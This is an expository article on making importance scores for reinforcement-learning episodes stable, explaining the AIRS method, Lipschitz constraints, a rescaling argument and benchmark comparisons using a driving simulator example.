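# Stable explanations of reinforcement-learning agents: how similar episodes are made to receive similar importance scores

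## What it means to explain an episode, and what it means for the explanation to be stable

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Such agents play video games, drive simulated cars and break into simulated computer networks. Most of them now choose their actions with a neural network, and nobody can tell from the network's weights why a particular run went well or badly. Explainable reinforcement learning tries to supply the reasons. Some of its methods score each step of a finished run by how much that step mattered to the result. A weakness of these scores is that they can differ greatly between two nearly identical runs. An explanation method that avoids this is called stable, although researchers also use the word for several other properties.

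### A car, a road and a barrier

Yu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *AIRS*, tested a method for scoring steps on four kinds of agent, including one that drives a car in the simulator MetaDrive. At every time step, the simulator gives the agent a list of numbers called the state, which describes the car's steering, direction and speed, its distance from the lanes and its surroundings. The agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing an action from what it observes, turns this list into a command to accelerate, brake or steer. The simulator then moves the car and gives the agent a reward for moving forward at a reasonable speed, a penalty for a collision or traffic violation, and a reward for arriving without any penalty. One complete run is an episode, and the agent's total reward for the episode is the final reward.

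Suppose a car starts in the right-hand lane, steers left to avoid a barrier, and reaches its destination. Someone asking for an explanation could want to know why the car steered left at that moment or why the whole run succeeded. The first question is about a single action, and a good answer names features of the observation, such as the distance to the barrier. The second is about an outcome, so a good answer names the steps that led to it. In one successful episode on a road with several barriers, Yu and colleagues found the highest importance scores at the steps where the car was passing them. This makes sense because a collision there would have brought a penalty and prevented the car from earning the reward for arriving.

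Most research addresses the first question. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and sorts the methods by what they explain: a whole policy, a sequence of interactions, or one action. It covers 54 works on which features led to an action. By comparison, 13 works explain a sequence, and only four of those identify the sequence's most important elements.

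Researchers have continued to study whole runs. *TREX* (2026) explains agents with several objectives through their trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025), which covers teams of agents, randomises actions at selected states to find the time steps on which the reward depends. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) explains both behaviour and outcomes, but at individual states rather than over whole runs. A Shapley value is a share of credit calculated by a rule from game theory. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this kind of explanation to large versions of the code-breaking game Mastermind.

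An older shortcut is to derive importance from the agent's own outputs. Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe critical states as those where the choice of action has a large impact on the episode's reward. These states can be found, for instance, by checking for a large gap between the policy's highest and lowest action ratings. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) similarly derives a trajectory's importance from the agent's value function, which estimates how much reward the agent can expect from a given state onwards. Yu and colleagues object to using value functions for this purpose because an expectation averages over many possible futures, while the user wants to know about one episode that has already happened. A value function might mark the approach to the barrier as dangerous because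 cars in that position often crash, even in a run where this car got through with room to spare.

### A readable model of an unreadable agent

Saulières separates intrinsic explanations, where the policy itself has a readable form such as a set of rules, from post-hoc explanations, which a method produces after training and which don't require a readable policy. AIRS produces post-hoc explanations for the driving agent. It treats the policy as a black box and needs only the states of recorded episodes and their final rewards.

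It trains a second network, the explanation model, on these recordings to predict the final reward. The explanation model gives each step an importance score, multiplies the score by another number computed for that step, and adds up the products to get its prediction. Because the scores are part of this calculation, they can be read directly from the model and don't have to be estimated afterwards. The main rival method, EDGE, which Wenbo Guo and colleagues published in 2021, also explains an agent that already exists, and Saulières calls it a self-explainable model that predicts the final reward.

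The explanation model, not the car, computes the importance scores, so they primarily describe that model. If the model predicts the reward from a coincidence in the recordings, a user can follow its arithmetic perfectly and still learn nothing true about the driving. Fidelity, meaning whether the scores pick out the steps that really affect the agent's reward, therefore needs a separate test. Yu and colleagues test it by replacing the actions at the top-scoring steps with random ones and measuring how much the reward changes.

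### What can move the scores

The scores in the following table are invented, and each column adds up to 1. In episode B the car starts five centimetres further left than in episode A. The two runs are otherwise nearly identical and earn almost the same final reward.

| Step | What the car does | Episode A | Episode B | Episode A, explanation model retrained with another seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
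| 1 | Pulls away | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 2 | Nears the barrier | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 3 | Steers round it | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 4 | Returns to its lane | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Reaches the destination | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The same explanation model produced the columns for episodes A and B. A difference of only five centimetres moved the most important step from step 3 to step 2. This violates input stability, the property that the same explanation model gives similar scores to similar episodes.

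The last column uses the same episode, but the explanation model has been retrained with a different random seed, the number that fixes every "random" choice in a computation. Step 4 is now the most important. This is a failure of seed stability, the property that an episode receives similar scores when its explanation is produced again with another seed.

Random seeds can affect the scores during training, which begins from random weights, and later, when the method computes the explanation. Yu and colleagues give two examples of methods that can use randomness at this later stage. Both estimate importance from how a trained model's output responds to changes in its input. Smooth gradient averages that response over inputs with random noise added. Integrated gradients follows it along a path from a reference input, the baseline, and some versions draw the baseline at random. Either method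 can therefore give different scores when run twice on the same trained model. AIRS doesn't have this second source of randomness because its scores come from one pass through the trained network.

Chance in training is the harder of the two to remove, because a retrained model can be just as good as the original. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) examines models of comparable accuracy that make the same decision on the same input but use different features. Similarly, two explanation models could predict the car's reward equally well but credit different steps. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) cites earlier findings that integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, give volatile results when models are retrained with different seeds. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) distinguishes this kind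 of variation, in which one method gives different results for the same query from run to run, from disagreement between two methods applied to the same model.

Building a model to be readable may not make its explanations stable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that explanations made after training depend on which model the training produced, and proposes keeping the explanatory interface fixed, including the library of concepts used to write a model's explanations. The explanation model in AIRS has a fixed form, a sum of products, but it learns the scores in that form anew each time it is trained.

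A method can have either property without the other. A method with no randomness gives episode A the same scores on every run, but those scores may still change greatly if the episode changes by five centimetres. A very smooth explanation model may give A and B similar scores and, after retraining, give them scores that are again similar to each other but quite different from before. Yu and colleagues use one word for both properties. They design their model to give similar episodes similar explanations, but evaluate it by whether the critical steps stay the same across runs.

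Recent work also uses "stable" in two other senses, which have little to do with either of these. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025), an explanation is stable if adding a few more features to the ones it selected rarely alters the model's prediction. In *STACHE*, Elashkin and Grumberg (2025) measure the stability of the agent's decision by searching outwards from one state through neighbouring states until the action changes. For a well-trained agent in a small taxi game, the action "go south" held across a connected region of 125 states in one case, whereas "pick up the passenger" held in only three. Such a small region is appropriate because picking up is right only when the taxi and passenger are in the same place. A good policy can therefore change actions abruptly between neighbouring states, which affects how smooth its explanation should be.

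### Why users want stable scores, and what stability leaves open

The plainest reason is debugging. Yu and colleagues retrained the driving agent on the time steps that their method had scored highest. Over 500 test episodes the share of runs that arrived without a collision rose from 80% to 100%, and the average reward from 278.94 to 298.90. (Their table compares the agent only before and after, with no agent retrained on randomly chosen steps, so some of the gain may come simply from more training.)

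A second case is more convincing. Microsoft's CyberBattleSim simulates an attacker moving through a computer network, and in one failed episode the method rated a step in the middle as the most important. When the researchers replaced the action at that step with a random one, the agent went on to capture the whole network. In the original episode, it had been attacking machines it already owned. The simulator rewarded such attacks and did not penalize wasted time. Agents trained with both faults corrected succeeded in 99.7% of runs on one network layout, up from 89.3%, and in 92.5% on another, up from 80.5%.

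If a change of seed moves the highlight to a different step, an analyst will inspect that step instead and perhaps find nothing. Instability also makes agents harder to compare. When the scores for this week's driving agent differ from last week's, the developer cannot attribute the difference to the agent if scores also vary when the agent stays the same. Finally, a user who gets different explanations for two indistinguishable runs has little reason to trust either.

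A perfectly stable explanation can still be uninformative. If every step of every episode gets the same score, the scores will never change with a new starting position or a new seed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) makes this point about input features, noting that giving them all equal credit is perfectly stable but does not faithfully describe what the model uses. More realistically, suppose that the cars that crashed in the recorded episodes had mostly pulled away slowly. Every retrained explanation model might then assign most of the importance to step 1, and the analyst would see the same wrong answer each time.

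Checking an explanation for correctness is harder than checking it for stability, and the field has no settled way to do it. Of the 238 papers in Saulières's survey that belong squarely to explainable reinforcement learning, only 55 compare their explanations with those of another such method, and 55 include a user study. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, also say the field lacks shared metrics. They propose several for logical rules extracted from an agent's behaviour, including how closely the rules match what the agent does. More metrics may not settle the matter, because different measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders (*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, 2026).

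Asking users whether an explanation helped them is not a reliable way to find out whether it did. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four agents on the game Ms. Pacman, each with a different goal, and asked 100 people to work out an agent's goal from an explanation of its behaviour. Guessing would give 25% correct answers. People answered correctly 53.0% of the time with a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training, 34.9% with a forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps, 28.7% with a sentence naming its next action, and 22.5% with a heat map of what influenced that action. The two explanations that looked beyond the next action did best. This is mildly encouraging for methods that explain outcomes, although neither explanation scores past steps, and the forecast did clearly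 better than chance for only one of the four goals. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, as people who felt "very confident" after reading the next-action sentence were right 20.8% of the time. If users cannot tell whether an explanation is useful by how it feels, they may well place unwarranted trust in scores that merely look consistent.

### Lipschitz constant, gradient and Jacobian

To apply the requirement that similar episodes receive similar scores, we first need to define a numerical distance between inputs. In their taxi game, Elashkin and Grumberg add up the differences in numerical features, such as position, and add 1 for each mismatch in an unordered feature, such as colour. They note that the distance between the same two states can change with the choice of features, so the user partly decides what counts as "similar".

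The Lipschitz constant *L* of a function is the largest ratio between the change in its output and the change in its input, over all pairs of inputs:

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| ≤ *L* · |*x* − *y*|

The function *f*(*x*) = 3*x* turns inputs 0.01 apart into outputs 0.03 apart, so its constant is 3. In the table, the scores of episodes A and B differ by 0.35, 0.45 and 0.10 at three of the steps, 0.90 in total. If the episodes are 0.05 apart, the ratio is 0.90/0.05 = 18, so the constant of that explanation model is at least 18. A function that jumps has no finite constant, because two inputs on either side of the jump can be arbitrarily close while their outputs stay apart.

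The gradient of a function with one output lists how fast the output changes at a given point as each input changes while the others stay fixed. For example, the gradient of 2*x* + 5*y* is (2, 5), so raising *y* by 0.1 raises the output by 0.5.

When a function has several outputs, each output has its own gradient. The Jacobian is the table whose rows are these gradients. For the pair of outputs (2*x* + 5*y*, *xy*) at the point *x* = 1, *y* = 3, the rows are (2, 5) and (3, 1).

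If a smooth function's Jacobian is small everywhere, its Lipschitz constant is also small, so nearby inputs cannot produce distant outputs. A Lipschitz constant concerns every pair of inputs, which is too many to check in practice, but a program can compute the Jacobian at each recorded episode during training. Yu and colleagues therefore express the goal of stable scores as a Lipschitz constraint and train their model with a penalty that contains a Jacobian.

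## How an explanation model scores the steps, and why the scores can jump

The most direct way to find out which steps of a drive mattered is to replay it many times, put a random action at a different step each time, and see how much the reward changes. Yu and colleagues report that this takes almost six days for 500 driving episodes. AIRS takes about 13 minutes, including training, because it learns to predict the reward instead of replaying the drives. However, the steps can get very different scores even when the predicted rewards are the same.

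### From recorded states to importance scores

Yu and colleagues begin with a simple model and explain why it won't do. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of summarising many numbers by a few, to reduce each state to one number. It multiplies that number by a weight and adds up the results over the whole episode:

*r* = *θ*₁ · PCA(*s*₁) + … + *θ*ₙ · PCA(*s*ₙ) + *b*

Here *r* is the predicted final reward, *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the states, and *b* is a constant. The weights come from a linear regression on all the recorded episodes, and the steps with the largest weights count as the most important.

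Since all episodes share these weights, they all get the same explanation. MetaDrive places its obstacles at random, so one car may meet a barrier at step 200 and another at step 600, but step 200 would score the same for both. Yu and colleagues also object that the formula treats each state separately from the ones before it, and that PCA may discard much of the information in a long list of numbers.

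AIRS keeps the sum but uses neural networks for its parts. First comes the encoder *H*, a recurrent network, which means that it processes the states in order and carries a summary of the earlier ones forward. For each step *t* it outputs a list of numbers, the hidden vector *x*ₜ. Two more networks take this vector as input. The contribution network *g* turns it into a single number, which does the job of PCA. The importance network *θ* turns it into another number, which replaces the fixed weight. The predicted reward is

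*r* = *θ*(*x*₁) · *g*(*x*₁) + … + *θ*(*x*ₙ) · *g*(*x*ₙ) + *b*

Because the weight now depends on the hidden vector, a step near a barrier can get a large weight no matter when it occurs in the episode. Training adjusts all three networks together to reduce the sum of the squared error in the predicted rewards and a stability penalty.

AIRS then filters out the time steps at which the state correlates weakly with the final reward across the recorded episodes. Yu and colleagues reason that such a state probably occurs in most episodes, however they end. In their experiments, the filter kept the unbroken block of steps with the highest correlation, half as long as the episode. They set driving episodes at 1,000 steps, so 500 remained. A step's importance score is the absolute value |*θ*(*x*ₜ)| if it lies in that block and 0 otherwise.

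The absolute value removes the sign, so a high score doesn't show whether the step raised or lowered the predicted reward. The score also leaves out *g*. A step with *θ* = 5 and *g* = 0 scores 5 but adds nothing to the prediction, while a step with *θ* = 0.5 and *g* = 100 scores 0.5 but adds 50. In ordinary regression, a weight makes sense by itself because the input has a fixed unit. A weight of 3 on speed, for example, means three more points of reward for each extra kilometre per hour. The output of *g* has no unit and is just whatever number made the predictions accurate.

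AIRS borrows its stability penalty from *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018). The method in that paper avoids part of this problem. It explains a prediction by listing each feature's weight and the value that the weight multiplies. That value is also meant to represent something a person can recognise, such as a type of pen stroke in a handwritten digit.

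### The same predictions with different scores

Without a fixed unit for *g*, the scores can change while the predictions stay the same. Yu and colleagues don't give the following derivation, but it uses only their formula.

Take any function *c* that assigns a positive number to each hidden vector. Replace *θ*(*x*) by *c*(*x*)*θ*(*x*), and *g*(*x*) by *g*(*x*)/*c*(*x*). The new product is

*c*(*x*)*θ*(*x*) · *g*(*x*)/*c*(*x*) = *θ*(*x*) · *g*(*x*)

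The *c* cancels, so every product and every predicted reward stays the same. But the score of step *t* is multiplied by *c*(*x*ₜ).

This is harmless if *c* is the same number everywhere. With *c* = 10, every score is ten times as large and the ranking of the steps doesn't change. It becomes a problem when *c* differs from one hidden vector to another. The next table shows *θ* × *g*, using invented numbers, for the middle three steps of episodes A and B, the two drives that start five centimetres apart. The other steps contribute nothing, and the constant *b* is 200.

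| Step | Model 1, episodes A and B | Model 2, episode A | Model 2, episode B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nears the barrier | 2 × 10 = 20 | 2 × 10 = 20 | 8 × 2.5 = 20 |
| Steers round it | 5 × 8 = 40 | 5 × 8 = 40 | 1 × 40 = 40 |
| Returns to its lane | 1 × 20 = 20 | 1 × 20 = 20 | 1 × 20 = 20 |
| Predicted reward | 280 | 280 | 280 |

Model 1 gives the two episodes the same scores after rounding: 2, 5 and 1. Model 2 is Model 1 with *c* = 4 where car B nears the barrier, *c* = 1/5 where car B steers round it, and *c* = 1 at the other steps. Its scores are still 2, 5 and 1 for episode A, but 8, 1 and 1 for episode B. The most important step in episode B is now approaching the barrier instead of steering round it, although both models predict a reward of 280 for both episodes. If the recorded reward was 279, both models are wrong by 1, so we can't use prediction error to prefer Model 1.

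Such a function *c* exists because the hidden vectors of the two episodes are close together but not identical, and a smooth function can take any values at separate points. But *c* would have to be very steep between them, and training may never produce such a function. The *θ* and *g* that Yu and colleagues trained on driving have layers of only 32, 16, 8 and 1 units, and networks that small may not be able to represent a function that steep. So the derivation proves that accurate predictions don't guarantee similar scores for similar episodes, but not that AIRS would give very different scores without the penalty. Yu and colleagues claim only that fitting the reward formula may not give similar episodes similar explanations, and they add the penalty for that reason.

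A gently varying *c* can also make the scores depend on the training run. Suppose *c* is 4 near the barrier and 1/5 during the steering in both episodes. A and B then get the same scores, 8, 1 and 1, but these differ from the scores under Model 1. If two training runs with different seeds produce different versions of *c*, the most important step changes even though each model is smooth.

The products themselves can also change, as long as their sum doesn't. A model could attribute 40 points to nearing the barrier and 20 to steering round it, and still predict 280. At the extreme, it could attribute the whole predicted reward to the last step. The last hidden vector depends on every state in the episode, so it may contain all the information needed to predict the reward. A model that used only this vector might predict rewards very well, but it would score the arrival as the most important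 step of every drive.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola write that a model whose weights depend on the input is, without further constraints, surely no more interpretable than any other deep network. To see why, let *F* be any function of a single non-zero input *x*, however complicated, and set *θ*(*x*) = *F*(*x*)/*x*. Then *θ*(*x*) · *x* = *F*(*x*). The left side looks like a weight times an input, but the "weight" contains all of *F*.

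*Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) reviews attacks that alter a network's parameters so that it predicts about as well as before while its explanations change for many inputs at once. Such an attack can hide that a model discriminates. These attacks target explanations computed from gradients, and sabotage is not a concern in a driving simulator, but they confirm that good predictions are weak evidence for a particular explanation.

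### How a small difference can grow

After training, *θ*, *g* and *H* are fixed, so two episodes can receive different scores only if their states differ. Several parts of the calculation can enlarge that difference.

The encoder is one possible source of the jumps. At each step it combines the new state with its summary of the earlier ones, so a difference early in the episode affects everything after it. Suppose each step enlarges the difference between two episodes' summaries by 1%. After 15 steps the difference is 1.16 times as large, and after 1,000 steps it is about 21,000 times as large. If each step shrinks it by 1% instead, it has practically vanished after 1,000 steps. Real recurrent networks fall between these cases. The rate varies from step to step, and the numbers in a hidden vector are often bounded, which eventually stops the growth. Still, a five-centimetre difference can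 grow far more over a 1,000-step drive than over a 15-step episode. Yu and colleagues didn't measure how far apart *H* places two similar episodes, so amplification by the encoder is plausible but unproven.

A similar problem occurs in image recognition. In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) attacked the networks of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola. One part of such a network turns an image into a few "concepts", and another gives each concept a weight. The researchers trained one with 12 concepts on handwritten digits, then altered the images slightly, changing each pixel by at most 0.3. They could make the concepts of a 9 resemble those of a 2 while the network still classified the image as a 9. Across the test set, an altered image's concepts were typically closer to those of some image of a different digit than an unaltered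 image's concepts were to those of its nearest neighbour of the same digit.

The weights *θ* hardly moved during these attacks, and a second network in the study had weights that never change. By the usual Lipschitz measure its explanations are perfectly stable, yet Zheng and colleagues altered them too by attacking the stage before the weights. AIRS may be more exposed than either network, because its *θ* receives only what *H* produces, so any disturbance in *H* reaches the scores. In the first image network, *θ* works directly from the image, so a disturbance in the concepts can leave *θ* unchanged. On the other hand, Zheng and colleagues searched for the most damaging alterations they could find, and two drives that differ by accident will rarely differ in the most damaging way.

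A jump can also occur after scoring, when AIRS picks out the critical steps. In short episodes, it selects the single step with the highest score. If step 30 scores 0.50 and step 70 scores 0.49, a change of 0.02 in either score can move the selection by 40 steps. Making *θ* smoother doesn't remove this problem, because AIRS must still choose one step or the other. In the driving task, AIRS instead selects the 50-step window with the highest average score. This reduces the effect of noise in single steps, since raising one score by 0.5 raises the window's average by only 0.01, but the selection can still jump when two windows are almost tied.

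The filter also cuts off abruptly. It keeps the same block of time steps for every episode, so the scores for an event depend on when it happens. Suppose the block ends at step 500. Car A passes the barrier between steps 480 and 500, and car B, which is identical but slightly slower, passes it between steps 501 and 521. Every step at which car B passes the barrier then scores exactly 0.

A low correlation isn't always a good reason to drop a step, either. If drifting left and drifting right both lead to crashes, the car's position may decide the outcome yet barely correlate with the reward, because the two directions cancel out. Still, Yu and colleagues found that their method picked out critical steps less accurately without the filter.

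Methods that read importance from gradients have a further weakness. Many neural networks consist of units called ReLUs (rectified linear units), which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. The output of such a unit has no jumps, but its slope does: it is 0 on one side of zero and 1 on the other. Take the function

*f*(*x*) = *x* + 9 · max(0, *x* − 1)

At *x* = 0.999 the output is 0.999 and the slope is 1. At *x* = 1.001 the output is 1.010 and the slope is 10. The output barely changes, but an importance score based on the slope increases tenfold. Wicker and colleagues define the fragility of a gradient explanation as the gap between the largest and smallest gradient within a given range of inputs. Here that gap is 9 for any range around *x* = 1, however narrow.

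*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* therefore derives robust gradient explanations from Lipschitz conditions on the gradient, and adds a training term to encourage them. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* lists smoother activation functions, which replace the kink with a curve, among the remedies from earlier work. AIRS doesn't have this problem when it computes its scores, because they are outputs of *θ* rather than gradients, and the output of a ReLU network doesn't jump. The kinks are more relevant to the gradient methods that Yu and colleagues used for comparison.

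### Tests on classifiers and on game-playing agents

The best-known demonstrations that explanations jump in practice come from 2018 and concern classifiers. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) tested seven explanation methods. For a given input, they searched nearby inputs for the one whose explanation differed most relative to its distance from the original, which gives a local estimate of the Lipschitz constant. In one case, the original and altered photographs looked practically the same, and the classifier identified a bull mastiff in both, with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but the maps of the pixels that had influenced it were remarkably different.

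The search looks for the worst case, but random noise was sometimes enough to change the explanations. Adding it to images of handwritten digits barely changed the classifier's confidence, yet the explanations varied considerably. They varied most for two methods that alter or cover parts of an image and measure how the classifier responds.

In a smaller experiment on artificial data, the explanations from SHAP and from LIME, another popular method, were stable for a linear classifier and unstable for a neural network. Some of the instability may therefore come from the model being explained. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that whether an explanation should be more stable than the model depends on what the explanation is for. Someone debugging a model may want to see its erratic responses, while someone who wants to learn about the underlying phenomenon needs an explanation that leaves them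 out.

None of those seven methods has the form used in AIRS. The closest evidence comes from the self-explaining networks, which multiply weights by learned values and add up the products. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola trained them on handwritten digits with and without the stability penalty. Without it, slight changes to the same image produced highly variable and sometimes contradictory explanations. Prediction accuracy was little indication of this instability, since it was 99.11% without the penalty and 98.7% with the strongest penalty they tried. These results are consistent with the rescaling argument, but the published comparison of the explanations is an illustration, and these networks have no recurrent encoder.

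Comparable measurements on reinforcement-learning agents are hard to find. The most useful come from *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a set of games, trained agents and tests for comparing explanation methods. These methods explain single actions, not whole episodes. To measure stability, *XRL-Bench* makes small changes to a state, divides the relative change in the explanation by the relative change in the state, and takes the largest ratio. A value of 10 means that the explanation changed by up to ten times as much as the state, in relative terms, so lower is better. The table gives the results for the four games in which the state is a list of numbers.

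| Method | How it works | Dunk City Dynasty (basketball) | Lunar Lander | Cart Pole | Flappy Bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | Gradients | 1.261 | 2.623 | 21.104 | 7.355 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 1.465 | 2.800 | 13.713 | 10.339 |
| GradientSHAP | Gradients | 1.419 | 3.134 | 18.520 | 10.732 |
| TabularSHAP | Decision trees that imitate the agent | 1.023 | 2.646 | 30.734 | 11.403 |
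| SARFA | Altered inputs | 1.071 | 6.408 | 54.193 | 10.419 |
| Perturbation saliency | Altered inputs | 1.357 | 4.878 | 54.694 | 11.940 |
| TabularLIME | Altered inputs | 1.901 | 2.871 | 34.063 | 14.691 |

A developer can't safely assume that a method that is stable for one agent will be stable for another. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the gradient methods are the most stable, especially DeepSHAP, and that methods that alter inputs do poorly. Their results for Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, fit this conclusion. But in the basketball game, SARFA was more stable than all three gradient methods. In Pong, which they tested with screen images, DeepSHAP had the best value at 0.044 and GradientSHAP had the worst at 5.490.

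TabularSHAP is the method in the table most similar to AIRS, because it also trains a second model on recordings and explains the agent through that model. It came first in the basketball game, a close second in Lunar Lander, fourth in Cart Pole and fifth in Flappy Bird. Using a second model therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make explanations unstable, although TabularSHAP's decision trees are very different from AIRS's recurrent networks.

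The measure has a flaw that probably exaggerates some of these numbers. Xiong and colleagues' definition doesn't require the agent to choose the same action in the altered state. If a small change makes the agent fire a different engine in Lunar Lander, the explanation ought to change too. Such abrupt changes of action can be right, as with the taxi that Elashkin and Grumberg studied. Relative changes can also become very large when a score is close to zero, so a ratio of 54 doesn't necessarily mean that a user would notice much difference.

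More recent work has mostly examined other questions. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies how attention develops, and mentions only two earlier studies that move towards a quantitative and systematic analysis of what agents attend to. *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that its importance scores are stable, which is different from measuring their stability on near-identical inputs. The quantitative evaluations described in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) test fidelity and whether explanations help to improve the agent.

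A test that compares the step scores of two nearly identical episodes is even harder to find. Yu and colleagues varied the seed but not the episode. One reason may be that adding a little noise to the recorded states can produce a sequence that no car could drive, because each state has to follow from the one before. Rerunning the simulator from a slightly different starting position avoids this problem, but the second car may hit the barrier that the first one missed, and in that case the scores should differ.

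## The Lipschitz constraint: limiting how far the scores may move

Yu and colleagues write the goal of similar scores for similar episodes as an inequality. Let *X* be the list of hidden vectors that the encoder produces for one episode, and *Y* the list for another. If *θ*(*X*) and *θ*(*Y*) are the corresponding lists of scores, the AIRS constraint is

‖*θ*(*X*) − *θ*(*Y*)‖ < *L* · ‖*X* − *Y*‖ whenever ‖*X* − *Y*‖ < *δ*

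The bars stand for the distance between two lists, and *δ* sets how close two episodes must be before the limit *L* applies. (Read literally, the inequality fails for two identical episodes, because 0 is not less than 0, so it must be about different ones.)

Yu and colleagues don't give a value for *L* or *δ*, or say which distance they use. The usual choice is Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

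The missing value of *L* matters because a network like *θ* always satisfies the inequality for some *L*, so the constraint doesn't limit the scores until *L* is fixed. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) shows that the Lipschitz constant of a plain layered network is at most the product of its layers' constants. If each of the four layers of *θ* in the driving task stretches distances by a factor of at most 2, the whole network stretches them by a factor of at most 16. With large enough weights, the product could be a million, and the scores could then differ greatly between near-identical episodes.

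### Nearby pairs, all pairs and concepts

A global Lipschitz condition has no *δ* and covers every pair of inputs, however far apart. The AIRS constraint covers only pairs within *δ* of each other, but it can limit the scores just as tightly if *θ* satisfies it for all possible hidden vectors. Suppose it does, with *L* = 2 and *δ* = 0.1, and that *X* and *Y* are 1 apart. The straight line between them can be divided into 20 pieces of length 0.05, each short enough for the constraint to apply. The scores change by less than 0.1 along each piece, so they change by less than 2 over the whole line, which is the same limit the global condition gives.

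Mathematicians call a function "Lipschitz in the small" if the same *L* and *δ* work for all nearby pairs, and *On certain notions of precompactness, continuity and Lipschitz functions* (2021) compares this condition with several weaker ones. A lemma in *Shortcut Laakso spaces, pure PI unrectifiability and differentiability of Lipschitz functions* (2025) generalises the step from pieces to the whole, provided that any two points are connected by a path barely longer than the direct distance between them.

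Real episodes may not meet that requirement. Drives that pass a barrier on the left and drives that pass it on the right could produce two groups of hidden vectors with a gap between them, since a car that aims for the middle crashes. If the constraint covers only drives that can happen, and the gap is wider than *δ*, the scores of the two groups can differ by any amount. In that case *δ* does weaken the constraint, which is useful because the two manoeuvres may need different explanations.

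Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had defined a similar condition for their self-explaining networks, in which *h*(*x*) is the list of concepts found in an input *x*. They call *θ* "difference-bounded" by *h* if a single *L* satisfies

‖*θ*(*x*) − *θ*(*y*)‖ ≤ *L* · ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*y*)‖

for all inputs *x* and *y*. They thought that this might be too strict in practice, because real data often lie on irregular shapes within the space of possible inputs, and they only wanted neighbouring inputs to have consistent weights. Their networks therefore need only be "locally difference-bounded". For every input *x*₀ there must be some *δ* and some *L* for which the inequality holds between *x*₀ and every input closer to it than *δ*. Both numbers may vary from one *x*₀ to another.

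To see the difference, let *x* be a car's position relative to the centre of its lane, negative on the left and positive on the right. The only concept is the distance from the centre, |*x*|, and its weight is *θ*(*x*) = *x*. Cars at −0.2 and 0.2 share a concept value of 0.2, but their weights differ by 0.4. A difference bound would require 0.4 ≤ *L* × 0, which is false for every *L*, so *θ* is not difference-bounded. It is locally difference-bounded, with *L* = 1 everywhere. Away from the centre, a small enough neighbourhood lies entirely on one side, where the weight and the concept change by equal amounts. At the centre, moving 0.1 in either direction changes both by 0.1.

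AIRS uses one *L* and one *δ* for all episodes, and it measures change in the hidden vectors instead of in concepts. The closest thing to a concept in AIRS is the output of the contribution network *g*, since *θ* multiplies it. Measuring change in *g* could let unstable scores pass, as the invented Model 2 from the previous section shows. Between episodes A and B, Model 2's scores went from (2, 5, 1) to (8, 1, 1), a distance of 7.2, while the outputs of *g* went from (10, 8, 20) to (2.5, 40, 20), a distance of 32.9. The ratio is only 0.22, so this pair would pass a test with *L* = 2, even though the most important step changed. If the hidden vectors are 0.05 apart, the AIRS ratio is 7.2/0.05 = 144, and the pair fails. A test has to compare the scores with something other than *g*, because this kind of rescaling makes *θ* and *g* change sharply together.

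### How large a lead is safe

A user mostly wants to know whether the most important step will stay the same. If *L* = 2 and the hidden vectors of two episodes are 0.05 apart, the constraint keeps their score lists less than 0.1 apart. The same step will then be the most important in both episodes, provided its lead over the other steps is large enough.

Let *m* be its lead over some other step in the first episode. In the second episode, the top step's score changes by *p* and the other step's by *q*. The other step overtakes only if *q* − *p* is greater than *m*. Now

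(*q* − *p*)² + (*q* + *p*)² = 2(*p*² + *q*²)

so (*q* − *p*)² is at most 2(*p*² + *q*²). The squared changes of all steps together add up to less than 0.1² = 0.01, so *p*² + *q*² is also less than 0.01. Therefore *q* − *p* is less than √0.02, or about 0.141, and a step that leads by more than this stays on top. In general, a lead of √2 · *L* · *d* is safe for two episodes at distance *d*. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved the same rule for image classifiers, where it guarantees that a small alteration to an image won't change the predicted class.

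The √2 comes from the worst case, in which the top score falls and the runner-up rises by the same amount. If the scores start at 0.50 and 0.36, a change of 0.0707 in each takes them to 0.4293 and 0.4307. They swap places, although the distance between the old and new score lists is just under 0.1. Changes at other steps can't make this worse, because they count towards the same limit and leave less room for the top two scores to change. AIRS then takes absolute values and sets the filtered steps to 0. Neither operation moves two lists further apart, so the rule also holds for the final importance scores.

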